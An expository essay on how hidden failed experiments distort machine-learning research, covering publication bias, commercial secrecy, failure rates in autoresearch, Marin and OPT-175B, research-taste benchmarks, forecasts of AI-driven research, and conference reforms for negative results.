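A reader finds about 88 successes and no failures. More than half of the successes (47.5 / 87.5 ≈ 54%) are false, even though every researcher was honest and tested each idea only once. The reason is that useless ideas are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the useful ones. If p is the share of ideas that help, the false share of the published successes is

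0.05 (1 − p) / [0.05 (1 − p) + 0.80 p]

The share of published successes that are false falls quickly as ideas get better. With p = 20%, it would be only a fifth. It rises if researchers try several versions of each idea and report the best.

The hidden failures matter because a reader needs them to work out p. If the reader knew that 87.5 of 1,000 ideas had passed, and how reliable the tests were, the calculation would be simple:

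0.05 (1 − p) + 0.80 p = 0.0875, so p = 5%

Without a record of the 912 failures, readers can't tell whether the 88 papers came from 1,000 poor ideas or 110 excellent ones. The papers would look alike, and so would the trend in the best published result for a while, but a much larger share of the successes would survive a re-test if the ideas were excellent. In the example, a second test of equal quality would pass 32 of the 40 real improvements and about two of the 47.5 false ones, or 39% of all the successes. Zhao and colleagues found that 6 of 19 changes, about 32%, clearly beat the baseline before they corrected for the number of tests. The similarity is suggestive at most, because weak baselines in the original papers would also lower the share that holds up.

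When failures are hidden, researchers also repeat them. Lee points out that researchers can discover that an idea has already been published, but may never learn that they are repeating an unpublished failure. Karl and colleagues compare the field to a reinforcement learning program that receives no negative feedback. Suppose a second group of researchers, unaware of the first, tests the 912 hidden ideas again. They would find 8 of the 10 real improvements that the first group missed, and about 45 more false ones. Of the 53 new successes in print, 85% would be false. The repetition would still recover eight good ideas that a record of failure might have led people to ignore.

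Some knowledge of failure spreads by word of mouth. Senior researchers remember what did not work, which is part of why they choose projects well, and they tell their students and colleagues. This helps people in large, well-connected groups most, and is of little use to newcomers or to anyone who wants to count the failures.

### Commercial secrecy

Publication bias mostly keeps failures out of the public record. Companies that train large models also have reasons to withhold successes, so the effect of their secrecy on the record is harder to predict.

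A better training recipe is valuable partly because rivals lack it. Amodei's compute multipliers, for instance, would stop giving Anthropic an advantage if every competitor used them. Knowledge of a failure is commercially valuable too. If a company spends millions of dollars learning that a design breaks down at large scale, then pays to write up and publish the result, much of the benefit goes to competitors, who can avoid paying for the same experiment.

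Karl and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Bobtcheff and colleagues (2021), which models the publication of negative results as a game between competing researchers. Publishing them is best for both the researchers and society only when competition is not too fierce. In a winner-take-all race, such as a race to file a patent, each competitor does better by letting the others pursue the same dead end. Competition between the leading AI companies is closer to such a race than most academic research is, although several companies can sell similar models at once.

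Secrecy probably hides the most informative failures. Some methods fail only when a model becomes large, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion parameters and MiniMax's linear attention did in its larger experiments. Few universities can afford such tests. When a company describes a failure, it may be because outsiders asked, as MiniMax's users did. The published failures at large scale are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample.

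The two filters can work in opposite directions at once. Suppose that companies test another 1,000 ideas of the same quality, but rerun every apparent success before they believe it. They end up with 32 real improvements and about two false ones, and they publish five of the 34. The public record now lists about 93 successes, of which about 48 are false, and it leaves out 27 real improvements. Anyone who took the list at face value would overestimate how many ideas work and underestimate what the best-informed company can do.

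Secrecy distorts some estimates more than others. Studies of the speed of progress are fairly well protected, because a secret improvement still makes a released model better, and outsiders can test that model. But they also need to know its training compute, and they can't test models that a company doesn't release. Secrecy affects ablations more, because researchers can only remove a component that someone has described. Ablations would therefore leave the effect of an undisclosed method unexplained. Such methods may account for part of the 6.5-fold gap that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain, but the gap could also have other causes.

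There is little direct evidence of how much companies know that outsiders don't. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the AI newsletter writer thezvi, describes how several forecasters expected faster progress after METR reported from inside Anthropic. That would fit a public record that understates progress, but thezvi thought the forecasters had learned little that was new, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their internal work and people had not believed them. The episode also concerned the overall speed of AI research, not how many experiments had failed.

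Outsiders cannot calculate a company's success rate because companies publish neither the full list of their improvements nor the number of their attempts. A company could calculate its own rate if its employees logged every experiment, including those they stopped after an hour.

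## How many attempts fail for each one that works?

A few public projects have kept logs that include failures. In the small automated experiments where someone counted the results, between 3% and 20% of attempts worked, so roughly four to 34 failed for each success. Records of larger projects suggest higher success rates, but those rates are based on counts of different things.

### Automated experiments on a small model

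In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a script of about 630 lines that lets an AI agent improve the training of a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent reads the training code, changes something, such as the learning rate, and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one chip. It then measures the loss on text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

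The agent ran 126 experiments overnight and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run, about 20 of roughly 700 experiments (3%) produced improvements. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12× speedup, so each improvement contributed only about 0.6% on average. Karpathy had thought the code was already well tuned, which may explain why the successes were few and small.

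Other runs had higher success rates. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports that the agent ran 276 experiments on the full version of nanochat and kept 29, or 11%. One user ran 35 experiments overnight on a small desktop computer and reported seven successes and 26 failures or crashes, which leaves two unexplained. Many people reported only the total gain. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, ran 37 experiments overnight and announced a 19% improvement but did not say how many experiments failed.

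These rates depend on the rule for keeping a change. A change with no real effect has about an even chance of slightly lowering the measured loss. If the loop kept every change that lowered it, and even a tenth of the 700 changes had no real effect, about 35 would have passed by luck, which is more than the 20 Karpathy reported. Either nearly all the changes were clearly harmful, or the 20 are only the ones he confirmed later.

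One user asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the test text, since the agent could end up fitting that text's quirks. The speedup on the larger model is good evidence that the 20 improvements are real as a group, but showing that each one helped would require removing them one at a time.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of using programs to search for good training settings and network designs. He replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and consult the internet. Comparing the agent with a random search that also gets 700 trials would show how much those abilities add. When Li and Talwalkar compared architecture search with random search in this way, most of its supposed advantage disappeared.

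Nanochat's development log also includes some failures. According to Wang's (2026) blog post explaining the project's code, one was orthogonal initialization, a way of choosing the starting weights, which did not help. By comparison, the history of the NanoGPT speedrun consists mainly of the records that contestants set.

### Failures in large projects

Marin is a project that trains language models in public. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* lists dozens of experiments, and 16 of the entries state a conclusion. Five of those found no gain. Three tested cleaned-up text from Wikipedia, arXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange in the last phase of training. A fourth mixed several text formats, and the fifth tried a published method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones, which the team judged "not worth it" compared with its own rule.

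A success rate of 11 in 16, or 69%, would be misleading. One of the 11 conclusions is that an extra loss term "seems not harmful", and another is that AdamW's best settings hardly changed across three tests. Both are useful findings, but neither is an improvement. About 20 other entries state no conclusion, and the team hand-picked what to list.

Marin's largest model, with 32 billion parameters, ran into a problem that took several attempts to solve. As Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) relates, the team began with a Llama-style design and the data mixture that had worked best for its model with 8 billion parameters. The loss kept jumping suddenly, and after 80,000 steps the jumps became impossible to control. In its retrospective on the run, Marin describes five remedies that did not solve the problem:

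- The team limited the size of the gradients more strictly.
- It limited the size of the updates that the optimizer calculated from them.
- It skipped updates that were unusually large.
- It rebuilt the optimizer's record of past updates from an earlier saved copy of the model.
- It replaced AdamW with Muon.

The sixth remedy was QK-Norm, which rescales attention vectors and also did well when Zhao and colleagues re-tested it. The jumps disappeared, and the loss recovered from the switch within about 10 billion tokens.

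Counting one success in six understates how much the remedies helped, because some of the failed ones made the jumps milder. The test of Muon was also unfair, because it used a learning-rate schedule designed for AdamW, and the team thinks Muon needed more tuning. The team had already considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out because its smaller model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had both been stable without it.

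The last phase of the run, in which the learning rate falls and the developers mix in better text, failed once for other reasons. The team found that questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had slipped into the training text, and that a weak shuffling method had probably grouped similar texts together. It repeated the phase from the start with cleaner data and a better shuffle, and the average score on 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. The ideas behind the first attempt were mostly sound, but mistakes in carrying them out had spoiled it.

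Meta published an even more detailed record of its model OPT-175B, which it trained in late 2021 to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two months on 992 chips, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes based partly on Meta's 114-page logbook, estimates that the chips did useful work only 52% to 59% of the time. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a university course text, adds that a bug in the training code wasted some of the team's early tuning runs.

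Zhang and colleagues also changed the training method during the run whenever the loss grew out of control. Four of the five changes helped at least partly. Lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier copy of the model helped, as did limiting the gradients more strictly and installing newer software. Resetting the scale used in the low-precision arithmetic helped only sometimes. After the fifth change, a switch to simple gradient descent, progress soon stalled and the team went back to AdamW. None of the changes had a control run, so the loss might have recovered without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publications usually omit these details because testing each change properly would take far more compute.

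| Record | Attempts | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, two-day run | about 700 | about 20 (3%) | Improved the small model and, as a group, sped up a larger one |
| Autoresearch, full nanochat | 276 | 29 (11%) | The agent kept the change |
| Autoresearch, one user's night | 35 | 7 (20%) | The user called it a success |
| Marin 32B, loss jumps | 6 | 1 (17%) | The jumps stopped |
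| Marin's experiment list | 16 | 11 (69%) | Any conclusion other than "no gain" |
| OPT-175B, changes during the run | 5 | 4 (80%) | Training became at least somewhat more stable |

The first three rows count nearly everything the agent tried, so they are the best evidence on the success rate of raw ideas. When Zhao and colleagues re-tested published changes, about 32% passed before correction for multiple tests. If raw ideas succeed less often than published ones, publication filters out many failures, though the experiments differ too much for a firm comparison. The rates for large projects are higher mainly because few teams risk an untested idea on an expensive run.

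### What the failures cost

A failure that takes five minutes on one chip hardly matters, but Marin's failed last phase used 1.074 trillion tokens. The training that produced the finished model used 6.437 trillion, so this one failure added 17%. For OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues estimated that ablations, baselines and downtime made the total cost about twice that of the model itself. They gave this estimate while discussing carbon emissions, and it includes hardware failures as well as experiments.

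Developers limit such losses by testing ideas cheaply first. Karpathy expects the leading companies to do this with groups of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones. In an invented example, a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas at one unit of compute each. It re-tests the best 30 at 20 units each, and then tries the best five at full scale for 200 units each. It spends

1,000 × 1 + 30 × 20 + 5 × 200 = 2,600 units

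If three of the five work, 99.7% of the ideas have failed. Testing the 970 ideas that failed in the first round took 970 units, while the full-scale tests of the two ideas that failed at that stage took 400. Testing every idea at full scale would have taken 200,000 units. A very high failure rate can therefore reflect an efficient process. However, the first round also discards ideas that work only at scale.

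There is some evidence that research is becoming more expensive. Barnett found that the compute used in papers introducing successful innovations grew about 2.5× a year, excluding papers that used almost none. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so spending on compute for each innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than the 4.3 × 10²³ that Meta used to train OPT-175B.

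This growth does not prove that good ideas are harder to find, because researchers who have more chips tend to run larger experiments. Barnett found that the number of chips and the size of experiments rise together. His totals leave out unsuccessful experiments, so they are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on what the innovations required, since researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less. He suggests interviewing researchers to learn what share of their total compute appears in published papers, which would make it possible to estimate from his figures how much compute went to failed experiments.

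### Choosing better experiments

The number of failures also depends on who chooses the experiments. AI researchers use the phrase "research taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two abilities in 20 AI models and 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities.

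The test has eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. The researcher, either a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The researcher then plans the next experiment. This repeats until the run has used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

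Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2×. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3× (95% confidence interval 1.15× to 4.37×). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03×. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

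A higher multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a lower failure rate. A model could reach the expert's score sooner because more of its experiments succeed, because its successes are larger, or because it learns more from its failures. It could even succeed half as often and still do better if each experiment took a quarter of the time. Jaffe and Sherburn did not report how many experiments failed, but they found that models had become better at continuing to improve their results. In the last ten of the 40 hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved their result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

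Opus 5.5 has a smaller lead in the quality of its final results. This measure has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly learning to match an expert's result with less compute, but their advantage in final quality is growing much more slowly.

People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped early, while people usually tested one change at a time. An agent like this may therefore record lucky results as successes, which would make the success rate in a log like autoresearch's too high.

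Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the models' ideas were. An AI model sorted 540 submissions into four classes, from standard recipes to methods with a component not found in the literature. No submission fell into the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ones. The experts invented nothing new by this standard either, as 72% of their submissions combined known components, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% altered a component. The tasks lasted only days and may have rewarded good combinations of known methods.

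In one night, 35 autoresearch agents on a shared network ran 333 experiments. The network's founder reported that they had independently rediscovered RMSNorm and other standard improvements that took human researchers nearly eight years to formalise. But language models are trained on papers that describe those improvements, so the result shows how quickly agents can apply known ideas and gives little evidence of how often unknown ones would succeed.

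### Does a high failure rate count against the all-fronts claim?

Defenders of the claim can answer that research works by selection, so we should expect many failures alongside fast progress. Autoresearch supports this argument, since about 97% of its experiments failed and it still produced a faster recipe in two days. Karpathy's claim is about the total effect of the successes in each part of the stack, and every part could improve even if 97% of the experiments on it failed.

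Failures would count against the claim if they were so concentrated in one part of the stack that it stopped improving. In Marin's list, four of the seven conclusions about data report no gain, compared with one of the nine others. But three of those four tested nearly the same idea on different sources of text, and Patel and Han found that better text contributed more than better recipes over six years. A part with many failures can still contribute a lot if its few successes are large.

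The cost of failure matters more for the future of progress than for its breadth. On a logarithmic scale,

yearly progress = attempts × success rate × average gain per success

If the gains multiply fully, a laboratory needs about six improvements of 1.2× each to become 3× as efficient in a year (ln 3 / ln 1.2 ≈ 6).

| Success rate | Attempts needed for 3× a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60 |
| 3% | 200 |
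| 1% | 600 |

Suppose the success rate falls from 3% to 1% because researchers have already found the easy improvements. A laboratory that still makes 200 attempts will find two improvements instead of six, and its progress will slow from 3× to 1.44× a year. If it triples the number of attempts, progress will continue at 3×, and outsiders who see only the finished models will notice no change. The trend then depends on a budget that has to keep growing. This is the best argument against forecasts that only extrapolate the trend, and it applies whether progress comes from many parts of the stack or only one.

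The autoresearch result shows how far such an extension can go wrong. At 0.6% per improvement, a 3× gain would take about 190 improvements, or between nine and ten runs like Karpathy's. At two days per run, the agent would finish in less than three weeks, but it would almost certainly run out of easy changes to the same small program long before then. How quickly the success rate falls as a program improves would be more useful for forecasting than the average over one run. A complete log of the attempts in order would show this.

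### What it means for AI that improves AI

The same question is central to the debate over whether AI could speed up its own development. Forecasters often describe research with an equation from the economics of growth:

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β, so steady progress requires R to grow as fast as S^β. If AI systems do the research and R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(1−β), which rises over time if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports that existing estimates of the returns to research, which equal 1/β in this equation, fall on both sides of 1.

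The missing failures can affect which side an estimate falls on. Suppose that efficiency triples each year, that a fixed number of innovations succeed, and that the compute behind each one grows by 2.5× a year, close to Barnett's figure. If the compute spent on failures grows at the same rate, total effort also grows by 2.5×, so

β = ln 2.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.83

and the returns are about 1.2, enough for a runaway process. But suppose the total spent for each success, failures included, grows 1.5× faster than that. Effort then grows by 3.75× a year, β is about 1.2, and the returns are about 0.83, which is too low. A constant ratio of failures to successes would not change the estimate. A rising ratio would, and published papers cannot reveal it. The example treats compute as the only input to research, which is a simplification.

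Better research taste could offset the rising cost. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online essay, argues that taste determines how much experimentation a given amount of progress requires, and that with enough taste, researchers could infer the next design from existing results. As long as each doubling of taste took less time than the one before, taste would improve at an accelerating rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into an existing forecasting model of this kind, its probability of such an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

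Jaffe and Sherburn's tests also give reasons to expect a slower effect. The tasks use one chip and provide a quick, reliable score, while researchers at the leading companies work at much larger scale and often have to invent their own measures of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12× to 0.54×, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also did not measure how well the models choose which problems to work on. But they made little effort to get the best out of the models, which cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, so the tests may understate what a better-funded agent could do.

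Another of their experiments, which bears on whether taste could replace experiments, had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Always guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61 times the run's typical change between experiments. Repeating some of the experiments with new random seeds suggested that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues they will close 90% of it around October 2030. Researchers with such predictions could skip many experiments that are bound to fail. They would still need experiments to detect improvements smaller than the noise, which probably include most of those that autoresearch found.

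Ho adds that if most past gains came from a few changes whose benefits grow with scale, as the ablations suggest, software may not improve quickly without larger training runs, however good the researchers are. He considers the evidence for this limit suggestive but weak, and thinks automated researchers might find ways around it.

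## Should failed experiments be published?

Hidden failures make published successes less reliable, so an obvious remedy is to publish the failures too. The case for publishing is strongest when a careful test contradicts something researchers believed, and weakest for quick, abandoned runs, which probably make up most failures. Conferences have begun to accept careful negative results, but their new rules will not give readers the counts of failed attempts they need to calculate a success rate.

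### The case for publishing

When several teams solve the same problem, the overlap does little harm. Karl and colleagues give the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two image networks that separate teams developed in parallel. Both were published, so other researchers could learn from each. Repeating an unpublished failure brings no such benefit. A published report would warn the next team and give anyone who still believed in the idea a better starting point. A reader might also see a fix that the inventors had missed.

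Readers could also judge a claimed success in light of the number of attempts behind it. On the tests that Zhao and colleagues used, the best of 20 useless variants would beat a well-measured baseline by about 0.4 percentage points on average, through luck alone. A single useless variant would do that well only about 3% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports the gain but not the number of attempts.

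Nobody knows how much publishing failed experiments would reduce waste. Lee cites a 2009 estimate that 85% of research investment is avoidable waste, partly because researchers overlook earlier evidence, including unpublished failures. That estimate appeared in a medical journal, and medical studies can take years. But repeating a failed experiment on a small neural network may take less time than finding and reading a report about it.

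The easiest option is to describe failures in papers about successes. Redmon and Farhadi did so in an influential 2018 paper, and the organisers of iWildCam 2022, an image-recognition contest, encouraged entrants to share surprising negative results. Karl and colleagues want conferences to encourage such passages, even short ones in an appendix. But they don't want reviewers to reward papers for including them, because some authors might then invent "fake failures".

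### What a failed run can prove

The usual objection to publishing failed experiments in machine learning is that a failure may only mean the researcher tuned the method badly. A 2018 essay compared showing that a method does not work to proving that dragons do not exist. A failed training run leaves other learning rates untried, just as a search that finds no dragon leaves other places unexplored.

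A short calculation shows when the objection holds. Let p be the chance, before any test, that an idea helps, and let s be the chance that the test detects an idea that does help. As in the earlier example, 5% of useless ideas pass by luck. After a failed test, the chance that the idea helps is

(1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + 0.95(1 − p)]

The table compares a careful test, which detects 80% of useful ideas, with a careless one, which detects 20% because the method is badly tuned.

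| Chance before the test | Test | Chance after a success | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Careful | 46% | 1% |
| 5% | Careless | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | Careful | 94% | 17% |
| 50% | Careless | 80% | 46% |

A failure in a careless test hardly changes the odds that an idea works, so the critics are right about badly tuned runs. A failure in a careful test changes them much more if the idea seemed likely to work, lowering its chance from 50% to 17%. If the idea seemed unlikely to work, a careful test that fails is also good evidence, but it only confirms what most readers assumed.

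Karl and colleagues reply that the same objection applies to successes. The table only partly supports this, because even a success in a careless test considerably raises the chance that the idea is useful. But the table assumes that useless ideas rarely pass. If a weak baseline lets 20% of them through, a careless test passes useful and useless ideas equally often, so a success is no evidence that an idea is useful.

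The volume of reports is a separate problem. Lee, who favours publishing failures, warns that a flood of low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of them. ICLR had about 0.9 submissions per reviewer in 2026. If each submission had come with ten short reports of failed experiments, and each report had needed only one reviewer, reviewers would have had about nine more reports each to check, on average.

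### Sorting failures by cause

To separate useful reports from noise, Lee suggests three categories:

- **Methodological failure (type A):** the test itself was flawed, for example because it used too few samples.
- **Substantive null result (type B):** a sound test gave a negative answer.
- **Ambiguous failure (type C):** nobody can tell whether the idea or the test was at fault.

Lee thinks a sound null result is almost always informative. A flawed test is worth describing only if other researchers are likely to make the same mistake. Lee gives no rule for ambiguous failures.

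The categories fit some of the better-documented failures in deep learning. Narang and colleagues tried many settings when they re-tested the Universal Transformer, so its failure is close to a sound null result. Marin's trial of Muon was a flawed test, because the team used a learning-rate schedule designed for AdamW. MiniMax's trouble with linear attention is ambiguous to outsiders, because the company published no figures. Most short runs would also be ambiguous, because one run with one group of settings cannot show whether the idea or the tuning was bad.

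Lee calls the scheme preliminary and has not tested whether people would apply it consistently. They might not, since the trained labellers who sorted reviewers' shortcuts in the NLP study agreed only moderately. Authors would also be tempted to describe their own failed experiments as sound.

### Workshops and a proposed track

Several outlets for negative results have struggled. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal for negative results in NLP and machine learning that has seen little recent activity, and a 2011 special issue of a data-mining publication that had no successor.

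Two workshops have lasted longer. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invites unexpected or negative results that matter for future research or expose bad practice. I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which began as a NeurIPS workshop, accepts negative results from all of machine learning. Its 2026 *reviewer guidelines* allow papers of up to four pages and "tiny papers" of up to two. Reviewers can nominate a paper for an award for the most surprising negative result. Short formats make failures easier to write up, but Karl and colleagues think one workshop a year for all of machine learning gives researchers too little chance to publish them, and they want similar outlets in each subfield.

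*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., June 2025) proposes a more prominent venue, a conference track for peer-reviewed papers that challenge earlier ones. Critics could show that a result does not reproduce, or that the original authors drew the wrong conclusion from a correct result.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that large conferences, unlike journals, have no editors who can retract a flawed paper or attach a correction. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where other researchers can easily miss or dismiss what they write. One researcher found that the inventors of a new optimizer had compared it with a badly tuned baseline, but documented this only on Twitter, thinking the field would not value a paper about it. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly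 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed track could attract petty or hostile papers, so they want reviewers to reject nitpicking and let the criticised authors respond. Critics also make mistakes. One team reported that a method for protecting networks against malicious inputs did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. The track would cover only published work, so it would miss new methods that failed and were never published.

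Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal as a position paper at NeurIPS 2025. A panel there, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, also discussed it, along with a paper on the flood of AI-generated survey articles. NeurIPS has since created two related outlets.

### The rules at the main conferences

For 2026, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types, including Negative Results (NeurIPS, 2026). It tells reviewers that reporting that an experiment failed is not enough. The paper has to analyse the failure in depth, and the result has to contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. The paper does not have to offer a remedy.

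Requiring failures to be surprising makes sense for a conference with limited space, because a careful experiment that fails changes opinion most when people expected it to succeed. But most failures are unsurprising, so the category cannot be used to estimate how often ideas fail.

NeurIPS gives two examples of suitable papers. One showed in 2016 that classical explanations of why models do well on new data could not account for neural networks. The other proved in 2017 that several definitions of a fair risk score cannot all hold at once. Neither covers a new method that lost to its baseline, so researchers with that kind of failure have little guidance. NeurIPS lists the original capsule network paper under a different type, Concept & Feasibility, for very original ideas that a single paper cannot fully validate. Researchers could therefore submit a similarly unproven idea today, but anyone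 who later found that capsules do not scale would have to show that the finding was surprising.

The second outlet is a track for reproducibility studies. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 with volunteers trying to reproduce published results. It is now an official track, and a careful study that fails to reproduce a result counts as much as one that confirms it. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which slows the process but adds a full review. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The conference opens on December 6, 2026, so it is too early to judge whether either outlet will change what researchers write up.

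The 2026 main-track review form for ICML, another leading conference, has no separate category for negative results. But ICML tells reviewers that new insights from evaluating existing methods count as original. This helps researchers who re-test a well-known method more than those whose own new method failed.

ICLR told its 2026 reviewers that a paper can be valuable without state-of-the-art results, but its call for ICLR 2027 has no category for negative results. The organisers ask first-time authors to keep working if they are not certain that everything in a paper is correct. This request may discourage careless reports of failed experiments, but also honest ones, because it is hard to establish a failure with certainty.

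### Accepting papers before the results

Registered reports remove the influence of results more directly. Researchers submit their question and method before running the study, and a journal that approves the plan promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome. The psychology figures cited earlier, 96% positive results in ordinary papers and 44% in registered reports, come from a 2021 comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens. According to Lee, the comparison covered 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports.

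Chance cannot explain a gap of 52 percentage points, since the standard error of the 44% figure is only about six points. The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many negative results are missing. If 44% of all ordinary studies, published or not, had come out positive, the roughly 146 positive papers would imply 146 / 0.44 ≈ 332 studies, of which 186 were negative. Only six negative ones appear in the sample, so about 180 would be missing, more than one for each published paper. The true number is probably lower, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and some may have reworked negative results until they looked positive and published them as ordinary papers.

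Machine learning has not adopted the idea. NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 on preregistration, the related practice of publicly recording a plan before an experiment. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe such efforts as small, with few submissions compared with the main conferences, and note that AI venues do not require preregistration. They cite research in which scientists who had preregistered studies reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended the practice.

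Karl and colleagues attribute the lack of interest partly to the field's speed and researchers' need for flexibility. Quick experiments create another problem. A psychologist cannot know the result before recruiting participants, but a machine-learning researcher can run a small experiment overnight and register the plan the next morning, which would be hard to detect.

As a compromise, Karl and colleagues suggest two-phase review. Reviewers would first judge the idea and the experimental design without seeing results, then check the full paper. This suits a fast field because authors can finish their experiments before they submit. But it is weaker than a registered report, because reviewers see the results before the final decision and authors may still choose not to submit a failure.

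### What AI systems learn from a one-sided literature

Language models learn about research partly from published papers. If those papers mostly describe successes, a model may overrate the chance that a new idea will work. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the problem with a "null result gap":

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share of published hypotheses that are true)

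In psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 92% and the second to be 36%, the portion of 100 studies that other researchers replicated, so Δ ≈ 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates Δ at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and gives no estimate for machine learning. These gaps may be too large, because a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false.

For an AI system that has to choose new ideas, though, the gap may understate the problem, because its definition leaves out every idea that was never published. In the earlier example, 1,000 ideas produced about 88 published successes, of which 40 were real. All the published ideas look successful but only 46% are, so Δ is 0.54. A system that corrected perfectly for this gap would predict that 46% of ideas work, when only 5% of the ideas people tried did.

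Chauhan also argues that AI research systems can enlarge the bias. They more readily retrieve papers that support a hypothesis, summarise what they retrieve too confidently, and rely on automated reviewers that prefer confident claims. Chauhan assigns these stages factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18. With lower factors of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the product is about 1.52.

These factors are estimates based on related research, such as a finding that language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of their summaries. Nobody has measured the factors in a working AI research system. Chauhan also assumes that every factor is at least 1, so the calculation can show how large the amplification might be but not whether it happens.

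Chauhan uses ego depletion, the theory that using self-control exhausts it, as an example of what could go wrong. Many early studies supported it, but a large preregistered replication found little effect. A system that retrieved only the early studies could recommend the theory as a promising basis for new research.

Lee makes a similar argument and proposes two experiments to test it, but has run neither. In the first, language models would estimate the chance of success for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available when each trial began. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about trials that failed. But the models' training data may include the results, which would hide any bias. Even an unbiased forecaster would give some failed trials a high chance, so Lee would have to compare the average forecast for all trials with the actual success rate.

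In the second experiment, models would make the same forecasts after reading about related successes, related failures, or both. In one version, they would also read why each failure happened. Lee predicts that successes alone will make the forecasts worse and that failures will help most when sorted by cause. If forecasts were worse with unsorted failures than with sorted ones, that would support careful sorting.

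Lee cites a 2025 study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training improved its predictions of reaction outcomes. In another study, researchers used only failed attempts to improve a generative model, raising its success rate on tasks with rare rewards by orders of magnitude. These results show that models can learn from recorded failures, but not that publishing failed machine-learning experiments would improve a model's judgement of new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models predict the results of machine-learning experiments, but an average error cannot show whether the models tend to be optimistic.

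### Records that AI agents keep

Lee thinks researchers used to have a good reason to leave failures unpublished, because finding a relevant one took more effort than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search far more text than a person could read, and agents like Karpathy's autoresearch can record every run automatically, so writing and finding a record both take little effort.

Such records would fit a database better than a conference. ICLR tells authors that a typical paper takes much more work than any current AI agent can do alone. Chauhan recommends databases of null results that AI systems can consult. Lee admits that a system nobody uses would solve nothing, but does not explain how to persuade companies to share commercially useful failures or researchers to do the extra work. Universities would also have to count these contributions in hiring and promotion.

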